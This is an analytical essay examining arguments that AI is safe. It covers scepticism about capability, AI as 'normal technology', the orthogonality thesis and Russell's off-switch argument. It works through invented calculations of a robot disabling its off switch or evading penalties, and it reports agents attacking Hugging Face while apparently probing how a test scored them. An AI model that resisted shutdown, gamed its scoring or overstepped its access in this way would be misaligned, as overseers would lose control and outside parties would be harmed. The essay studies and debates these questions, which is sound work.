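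Marcus does not conclude from his doubts that people can relax. His complaint about Coxon mainly concerned timing, and he expects AGI to arrive eventually by other methods. In December 2024, he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns, but not the entire species. Like Russell in his asteroid argument, he thinks even a 5% chance that he is wrong is reason enough to start preparing at once, partly because the global treaty he wants could take a decade to negotiate.

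To see why 5% might matter, we can borrow a figure from the adversarial collaboration, in which the worried participants' answers implied about a 23% chance of catastrophe given powerful AI. If there is a 5% chance that such AI arrives soon, the risk from that case alone is

0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0115

or just over 1%. Marcus gave the 5% only as an illustration, and he may well think 23% far too high. But someone who is 95% sure that AI won't get that far can still be left with a risk that most people would find intolerable in an aircraft or a power station.

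### Falling doubts and rising scores

Some of these doubts about the future imply that AI will do badly on tests that people can run now. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. AI scored 3.0% on it in May 2025 and 95.0% in a table that OpenAI published in September 2026. The later figure is the company's own, so it deserves some caution, but even a much lower score would have been a large improvement in sixteen months.

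Marcus had earlier published questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, including arithmetic for GPT-2 and everyday reasoning for GPT-3. The journalist Casey Newton reports in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024) that by 2023 the next model, GPT-4, got them all right. Newton quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who described a cycle in which a critic finds a task that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds a slightly harder one.

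Marcus replied that Newton had confused fixing an example with fixing a class of errors. Once somebody publishes a question and people discuss the answer online, both can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then answer that exact question correctly but fail on a slight variation. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed weaknesses in causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and in December 2024 Marcus still thought none had been robustly solved.

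Marcus's reply works better against the second series than the first. A company can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee that the model reasons equally well about other things. But François Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) counts Chollet among the scientists who think LLMs are relatively limited at this. A sceptic can therefore hardly call the test irrelevant to the doubt.

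The sceptics can still claim to have been partly right about how AI would improve. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024), the political scientist Dave Karpf pointed out that OpenAI's next big model was late and that people were calling o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, more promising than further scaling. He concluded that Marcus was right on this point. Marcus had told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides more data and computing power.

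But a claim of safety requires capability to stay low whatever methods developers use in the period under discussion, not just if they rely on scaling. If companies reach very capable AI by combining LLMs with new training methods and symbolic tools, Marcus may deserve credit for predicting the combination, but the AI will still be very capable. Newport says that AI is more than LLMs, and he cites systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars. This supports his argument that slowing Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop AI progress, but it also means that his doubts about LLMs don't cover everything that might become dangerous.

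Someone who calls AI safe because it can't do something loses that reason once AI does it, but may have others, so none of this proves that AI is dangerous. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Wallace and Garfinkel, doubted that very capable AI would come soon, but Garfinkel also doubted the later steps much more than Wallace did. The ARC-AGI-2 scores should therefore worry someone like Wallace far more than someone like Garfinkel.

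### Harm from AI that falls short

People also make the reverse inference, that AI is safe because it is weak. Newton divided the critics of AI into two camps. The first, mostly outside AI companies, holds that AI "is fake and sucks". The second, which he joined, is mostly people who build or study AI, and it holds that AI "is real and dangerous".

As Newton describes it, the first camp thinks that LLMs only predict and don't understand, that scaling brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent and that investors will probably never get their money back. They rarely state their conclusion that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, if ever. Newton thinks this view gives people false comfort, because they focus on what AI can't do and lose sight of how fast it is improving. He concedes that both camps think AI could go very badly, but this is hard to reconcile with his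 division, since it means the first camp isn't very comforted.

Marcus called the division a false dichotomy and accused Newton of assuming that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. People can make propaganda with a system that is blind to facts, and an army can choose targets with one that hallucinates. Marcus thinks LLMs are both wildly overrated and already dangerous, citing deepfakes, covert racism, and discrimination in jobs, insurance and housing.

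Karpf explains how this can happen by distinguishing two ways new technologies fail. In the first, a technology works as intended, but at a much larger scale than before and with results nobody expected. In the second, institutions come to depend on a technology whose flaws nobody has fixed. He thinks Newton saw only the first danger, while many sceptics worry about the second.

Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones on buildings and poles to locate gunfire. In 2012 the *New York Times* described it as part of a wave of advances in policing, and the main worry was privacy, because sensors in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had recorded a loud street argument. By 2024 the newspaper was reporting on an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. In his account, police departments spent millions on a product that made too many errors to rely on, failed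 to solve crimes with it and harassed a lot of black people. A failure in the laboratory would have hurt only the company and its investors, but this one harmed the public because governments believed the marketing.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic objects to the use of AI in war and health care. He thinks that overstating what AI can do encourages people to use it before it is ready, and makes those who don't know the technology more likely to accept its wrong answers. If so, doubting AI's capability can help prevent harm, because a doctor who expects mistakes is more likely to check for them.

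This kind of harm may not shrink as AI becomes more capable. A more accurate gunshot detector sends fewer officers to the wrong place if it is used the same amount. But people use better systems more, so the total harm can rise even as errors become rarer. As an invented example, suppose a medical system gets one case in 20 wrong and doctors use it for 10,000 cases a year. It makes 500 mistakes. If a better version gets only one in 200 wrong but doctors use it for a million cases, it makes 5,000. The extra mistakes might be worth accepting if the doctors would have made more without the system.

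In Newport's main example, by contrast, the AI did harm by being good at something. During a test of their hacking skills in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport says OpenAI took a common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of them into a poorly contained environment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He blames OpenAI's obsession with superintelligence, though he says the company may also have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public.

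He expects more "cyber mayhem" and no catastrophe. The day before, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport had compared the companies' increasingly powerful agents to horses with Gatling guns on their backs, let loose in Times Square. He clearly thinks more capability can make these agents more dangerous, even if they never come close to superintelligence. His doubts about superintelligence therefore don't rule out something like the month-long national blackout in the earlier example, which might only require agents that are very good at hacking.

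These critics hold separate views about how far present methods can go, how well current products work and how much harm those products do, so a single scale from weak and safe to strong and dangerous misrepresents them. The Los Angeles Times column that dismisses the risk of extinction also objects to job losses and to environmental damage from data centres. AI has to work fairly well before companies can replace people with it, but the environmental damage doesn't depend on how well it works, because a data centre uses just as much electricity when the answers are wrong.

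Riley, who counts himself among the sceptics, sorted them into eight groups and asked whether each believes that AI is fake or sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the eighth, a group of journalists he calls neo-Luddites. He relied on his own impressions rather than a survey, so the count is only a rough guide. Some of the groups are worried because AI works. Sceptics in education fear that students will use it to avoid the effort of thinking, and Riley points out that students would not be tempted if the technology were fake. The group that comes closest to saying AI will not cause extinction, around Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton, thinks AI is powerful, but not powerful enough to kill us all.

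## The view that AI will be capable but not powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they don't expect people to lose control of it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They mean that AI will transform the economy over decades, as those did, and that people can stay in charge of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

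The harm in question is catastrophe, either from misuse or from AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, job losses and surveillance, and they think these problems deserve more attention than catastrophe if their view of the technology is right. They describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They leave out military AI and say they don't know what will come after the world they describe, so someone who accepted every argument in the essay could still worry about autonomous weapons, or about AI at the end of the century.

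### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They describe the fear of losing control as a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, which then leads to a loss of control. They would rather stop very capable systems from gaining power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can do this, so they try to give such systems good aims.

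For example, a model may have all the skill needed to shut down a power station, but it also needs a connection to the control system, a working login and enough time before somebody notices. Whether the system could cause a blackout, the first factor in the earlier formula, therefore depends on both skill and access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the skill to grow and want people to restrict the access, which would be real decoupling if it worked.

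They think slow adoption will give people time to do this. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then customers have to change how they work. Factory owners took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to get much out of electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations adopt new methods even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminals' risk of reoffending, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

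Slow adoption also filters out badly behaved systems before they gain much power. If a robot is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. But a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop pretending could pass this filter. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect AI to help detect deception as well as commit it, and they point out that developers can examine a system's internals.

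Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on training the model itself to refuse harmful requests, because the model often has no information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a swindler. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also help against a misaligned AI. They would add controls from ordinary engineering, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs, making its actions reversible and cutting it off automatically when it crosses a set limit.

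### Where the doubts about capability come in

None of this requires AI to be weak, but Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that the controls will hold depends partly on limits to AI's capability, so the dilemma partly applies to them. They write that control is "much more tractable" if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. They also expect agents that single-mindedly pursue one goal over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, and they reject the idea of a sudden jump in capability through self-improvement.

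They made two of these doubts specific enough to test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that both tasks involve a lot of irreducible error, meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because chance affects the outcome, and they think skilled humans are already close to the limit this error sets.

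Skill at persuasion or at predicting people's behavior could turn capability into power. A very persuasive system might talk an employee into giving it a password, and one that could foresee how people would respond could plan around them. The predictions are also useful because events can prove them wrong, whereas a whole worldview is hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their worldview can look almost tautological.

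### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Its four preregistered experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

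The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best performers from a tournament the researchers held among 1,154 such workers. The strongest persuaders were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

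| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

In the first experiment, the AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments did better than the AI. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising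 real money for Save the Children.

These results don't strictly contradict the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Giving to charity costs money, but people often do it gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point in 2025, when they discussed an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, so they aren't inventing an exception to save a failed prediction.

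The results do undermine the reason they gave for it. If skilled humans were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could not have beaten world-class debaters by so much. Much of its advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Narayanan and Kapoor list speed as a human weakness but think it is irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess and a few jobs such as controlling a nuclear reactor. It evidently matters in written argument too. The experiments are weaker evidence about spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once.

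The phrase "against their own self-interest" is also unclear. Someone who sends their savings to a swindler usually thinks they are making a good investment. An auditor who approves a dangerous AI system may believe it is safe. Both act against their interests because somebody has changed their beliefs, and the AI in these experiments was very good at changing beliefs.

The prediction may well be true if it covers only people who know they are harming themselves, but that offers little reassurance, because manipulators rarely need people to harm themselves knowingly. If it also covers people who have been misled, the experiments are substantial evidence against it, though indirect, because nobody was trying to get the participants to lose their savings or break a rule at work. A closer test would give participants a bonus to protect and compare how often an AI and a skilled human could talk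 them into losing it for nothing.

### Forecasting

In February 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The article also mentions a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions.

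In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster explains that parity means AI and skilled humans are statistically indistinguishable on that test, not that AI outperforms people. The forecaster also describes the recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. This caution is more credible because the forecaster works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and came third in the spring Cup.

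The September Cup covered much more than geopolitics. The sample questions in Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, an article in Slovene, include the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond the passengers of one ship. A question about limits on data centres in American states and EU countries is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The Cup was also not a match against an organised team of trained forecasters, which they expected to be the hardest opponent to beat. But top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the people who lost probably had better help than "simple automated tools".

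The forecasting prediction has therefore not clearly failed, but AI has caught up with the people it was supposed to be unable to beat. If the remaining errors are mostly due to chance, AI's scores should level off soon. If AI pulls well ahead of superforecasters on elections and wars over the next year or two, the prediction will have failed. Telling the Future lists flaws that look fixable, such as trouble reading some web pages, which gives some reason to expect further progress. Speed also helps. The forecaster reckons that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week.

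People may keep an advantage for longer on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts there still think it is worse than the top superforecasters. An AI seeking power would need this skill in particular, since any plan depends on what would follow from each possible step. Human forecasters therefore seem to be ahead in the kind of forecasting that matters most for control, though nobody has measured by how much.

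### If AI improves itself

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, thinks these limits won't last. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that any calculation about what it can't do will be out of date. The group accepts that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. By comparison, the fastest human runs at about 25 miles per hour, which is far below the physical limit on speed. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them.

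People have guessed the limit too low before, but that doesn't establish where it is. The forecasters concede that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields are. The persuasion experiments support their side, while the forecasting results so far fit either view.

They also think Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts may be slow to adopt AI, but the AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do, and they already use their own models for research. Even in medicine, the forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having formally decided to adopt it. This is good evidence that adoption can be fast, but weaker evidence that AI is gaining power, because doctors can still ignore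 ChatGPT's advice.

The forecasters agree that external controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They doubt that the controls would stop something much more capable. A strong password protects people from ordinary criminals, but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services themselves need loyal staff as well as computer security.

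In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so society would change slowly even if research sped up without limit. They also expect self-improvement to be gradual, since AI developers already rely heavily on AI. The AI Futures Project replies that it too expects gradual growth, but very steep. The claim about deployment looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents could do damage without any customer adopting them.

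In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their case for safety had never rested on slow adoption alone. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that slow adoption supports their view about jobs, whereas their view about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same seems true of an AI that escapes from a laboratory. The same month, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and their co-authors criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916, but still accepted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Neither piece answers the argument about self-improvement.

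### What survives if the predictions fail

If only the prediction about forecasting proved wrong, the case for safety would weaken only somewhat. Defenders can use good forecasts too, and a system that predicts elections well still needs access before it can act. It would be more serious if the prediction about persuasion proved wrong, because nearly every control depends at some point on a person who can grant an exception.

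Suppose a bank makes large transfers only if two employees approve them, and a swindler has a 5% chance of fooling each one. If they decide independently, the swindler succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 attempts. An AI that doubles the chance of fooling each employee to 10% quadruples the risk to 0.01. If the bank then requires a third approval, the risk falls to 0.001, below the original 0.0025. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an institution could make up for better persuasion if it noticed the problem in time. The calculation also depends on the employees deciding independently, which is less likely if the same AI is talking to all three.

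Defences that don't rely on human judgement would hold up better. An AI can't get past a password check by persuasion, although it might persuade an administrator to reset the password. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen every order for dangerous sequences, no matter how persuasive the customer is. These defences would be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about both predictions.

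Many of the defenses against misuse don't exist yet. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are among the systems at real risk, and that protecting them will take investment and planning. They also admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this kind of work well. They are therefore claiming that AI can be safe from misuse if people do that work, and they are not very confident that people will.

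The AI Futures Project's objection is strongest against Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people could control a misaligned AI. If a system became capable enough to get around the controls, or to persuade the people in charge of them, its aims would matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor give little reason to expect those aims to be good, because their plan was to make the aims matter less.

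## The view that a powerful AI wants nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor want to make an AI's aims matter less. Other people who call AI safe deny that it will have any aims, most bluntly Marc Andreessen in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he profits if people share his optimism. His argument could still be right, and it doesn't depend on AI being weak.

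Andreessen expects every child to have an infinitely patient AI tutor. He expects AI assistants to greatly improve the work of scientists, doctors and heads of government, and AI advisers to help military commanders make fewer terrible decisions, so that fewer people die in wars. In the longer term, he expects cures for all diseases and interstellar travel. He reasons that human intelligence has raised our standard of living roughly 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and that AI will give us much more intelligence to use. He says we would be lucky if machines took over all existing human work, because prices would fall to almost nothing, people would spend the savings on new things, and the result would be a material utopia.

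He treats that last case as hypothetical and mostly writes about AI that makes people better at what they do. He keeps to this view in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), where the two discuss how AI agents are already changing software development, medicine and education. He still expects the long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive.

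The main harm Andreessen denies is that AI will decide to kill everyone. He writes that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it hasn't fought to survive for billions of years as animals have. He therefore calls the fear a category error, meaning that it applies an idea to the wrong kind of thing.

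If he is right, this is a strong reason to call AI safe from misalignment, because a system without goals would never try to cause harm, however capable it became. Most other reasons for calm are temporary. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he also thinks that change will come more slowly than utopians and doomers expect, because eight billion people make the world messy. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption, and it would only delay any harm.

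But a system doesn't have to be alive to have goals in the sense that matters here. A chess program isn't alive, and presumably feels nothing, but it reliably defends its king. A heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns, and its lack of desires doesn't make the target's pilot any safer. People who fear misaligned AI need only assume that it has goals in this thin sense, meaning that it chooses actions that bring about some outcome and changes them when something gets in the way. A toaster has no goals even in this sense, because it does the same thing whatever happens.

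In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities professor Alan Jacobs accuses him of a bait and switch. Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" when he describes the benefits, but says AI is only code when he describes the risks. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, without implying that it feels anything. That's a reasonable way to use the word, but then "wants to stay switched on" can describe behaviour too, and the question becomes how such systems will behave.

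### Pinker, LeCun and the drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, have a better argument for a similar conclusion. They accept that machines can pursue goals, but deny that intelligence alone will make a machine want to dominate us.

Pinker regards intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and thinks the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans often want power because we evolved by natural selection, in which our ancestors competed for food, mates and status. Engineers design AI, so he sees no reason for it to inherit that desire. LeCun made much the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. LeCun often points out that orangutans are nearly as clever as we are but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others, and that the people who most want power are seldom the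 cleverest.

These examples show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that AI companies are building that kind of intelligence. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. A model might learn to act on such motives by imitation, even though it never had to compete for food. Engineers also don't choose a model's goals in the way Pinker's argument suggests. They reward the behaviour they like during training, and then find out how the model behaves in situations they didn't anticipate.

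LeCun is less exposed to this objection than Pinker, because part of his confidence rests on what language models can't do. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and he still argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. But he does expect machines built by other methods to match and eventually surpass us, and he relies on their design to keep them safe. He wants what he calls objective-driven AI, which could only take actions that serve the objective people give it and respect built-in guardrails. In August 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy among the things engineers should hardwire.

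LeCun thinks future AI will be safe if engineers build it in a particular way, but nobody has yet built a human-level system that way. He also complains that language models are hard to control, because nothing in their design forces each answer to satisfy a guardrail. But if he is wrong about how far language models can go, they may become very capable without the design he relies on for safety. Someone who shares his view of evolution but not his doubts about language models should be more worried than he is.

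### Intelligence doesn't bring good goals either

Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. Bostrom is one of the best-known people who worry about superintelligence, and the thesis supports his view as well as Pinker's. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a brilliant machine need not be hostile, but it also need not be kind or care whether people are alive.

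A sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would be moved by moral truths. Even if they are right, engineers might build a planner that is extremely good at finding ways to reach its goal but is not rational in that sense. Making a chess program stronger, for example, doesn't change its goal of winning.

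The word "almost" covers some exceptions. A very simple system can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. To find out what goals real AI systems will have, we need to look at how developers train them and what results. Pinker also has to argue that developers will usually get the goals they intend, while Bostrom has to argue that wrong goals are likely enough to worry about and that many of them lead to the same dangerous behaviour.

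### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell replies to Pinker and LeCun that a machine doesn't need a survival drive to have a reason to stay switched on. A robot told to fetch coffee has such a reason, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, and nearly any other task would give it the same reason. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence, an idea the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in 2008. Bostrom later listed several sub-goals of this kind, including getting more resources and preventing others from changing one's goals.

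Here is how the reasoning works, with invented numbers. The robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and it always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, but this takes time, and there is a 1% chance that the café closes before it arrives. The two plans compare as follows:

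Leave the switch alone: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch even though it doesn't dislike anybody and nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. If the chance of being switched off were below 1%, it would leave the switch alone, because it would lose more than it gained by disabling it.

LeCun and Russell argued about this example on Facebook in 2019. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that people could add new terms to the objective whenever they noticed bad behaviour. He also thought a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it.

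This kind of safeguard works in the example. If the engineer subtracts 0.2 points for disabling the switch, that plan scores 0.79 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the penalty has to be larger than what the robot would gain by disabling it, which depends on the job. The penalty also has to cover every way the robot could avoid being switched off. A robot that loses points for disabling the switch may instead lock the door to the room it is in, or fetch the coffee by a route that avoids anyone who might press the switch.

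### What Russell's argument assumes

LeCun's point about delivery is right for a single cup. Suppose, though, that the robot's job is to bring coffee every morning for 1,000 mornings, and each morning there is a 0.1% chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver about 632 cups. If it disables the switch without penalty, it delivers all 1,000. Disabling the switch adds only a thousandth of a cup to the expected total on the first day, but about 368 cups over the whole job. If each cup earns one point, a one-point penalty for disabling the switch would therefore be more than enough to deter the robot on a one-day job, but far too small to deter it on the 1,000-day job.

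The argument is much stronger for systems that plan far ahead. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has little to gain from staying on. But companies want agents that can work on a task for days, and the longer the task, the more often something will threaten to interrupt it. An engineer could give the agent goals that extend only an hour ahead, but it would then be worse at the long tasks customers want to pay for.

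Russell also assumes that the machine has a goal it keeps to. A trained neural network may instead have a loose collection of habits, some of them in conflict, as people do. People who want coffee don't usually try to disarm everyone who might stop them from getting it. Training a system with a score also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that score afterwards. For example, evolution selected humans for having children, but many of us use contraception.

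Some mathematics supports Russell. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simple models, most possible goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, and a machine that is switched off has hardly any options left. But the theorem is about perfectly optimal behaviour, and Turner has since warned against reading much into it about the networks companies train, which may not optimise anything so consistently. This is probably the weakest point in Russell's argument when applied to present systems, though it may matter less if developers keep selecting agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles.

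The remaining assumption is that people will specify the goal imperfectly. Pinker doubts that a machine could be clever enough to run the world and yet so stupid that it misunderstands a simple request. Language models are some evidence for his view, since they usually interpret vague instructions correctly. But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it, as a swindler does with his victims. The worry is that training might leave the machine with a goal that differs from the one it was instructed to pursue, and better understanding wouldn't correct that.

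Russell's own remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want. He and his colleagues at Berkeley studied this in a simple model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it costs the owner 10. It can go ahead, or it can wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off:

Go ahead: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

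Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot can do better by leaving its owner in control of the off switch when the owner has information the robot lacks. A machine with an objective therefore need not resist being switched off, so instrumental convergence has exceptions.

But the remedy depends on the owner judging well. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, letting the owner decide is worth only 2 points, the same as going ahead. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, it gains from waiting only if the owner is wrong less than 5% of the time. A more capable machine may know more about what people want and so have less reason to defer to them, which is dangerous only if its confidence is misplaced.

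Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Russell is about whether people can correct their mistakes in time. LeCun expects bad behaviour to appear while machines are still weak enough to fix, as it has with other technologies. Russell fears that a capable machine would have a reason to prevent correction, though his argument does not establish how likely this is. Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but still thought a catastrophe by 2070 unlikely. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by designing systems without goals, and others test how often existing models misbehave.

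### Harm that nobody wants

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen in June 2023 with two examples that don't involve machine goals. The people who built the Chernobyl nuclear power station didn't want it to melt down, he wrote, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology didn't want to release a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so the Wuhan example proves little. Chernobyl is enough to make the point, because Andreessen's reassurances about AI also applied to the reactor, which wasn't alive and which people built, owned and were supposed to control.

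Andreessen could answer that engineers learned from Chernobyl and that nuclear power has a good safety record overall. Both claims are true, but the engineers learned after the disaster had happened. Patel also thinks AI could become more powerful than any human, in which case the first serious accident might be much harder to contain. An AI agent that treats obstacles as problems to solve might look for a way around the people trying to shut it down, which a reactor doesn't do.

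The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a recent test of these ideas. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. METR investigated and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the hacking test scored them. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR's account contains no sign of hostility. The agents apparently harmed an outside company because doing so was useful for something else. Finding out how one is scored helps with almost any test, so it looks like a small example of a convergent sub-goal. The incident also counts against the claim that people control AI simply because they build and own it, since OpenAI built and owned these agents but didn't know for about a week what they had done.

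Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can accept everything METR reported. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and those inferences could be wrong. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, so the attack is weak evidence of what an agent would do on an everyday task such as planning a holiday. Nobody died in the attack, and it doesn't show that the agents wanted to stay switched on or had any goal that outlasted the test.

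Andreessen complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. He has a point about extinction, since nobody can safely run that test. But Russell's argument also implies that a system with no hostile motive will sometimes harm outsiders when this helps it with its task. This more modest claim is testable, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence for it.

### Machines that serve people who do want things

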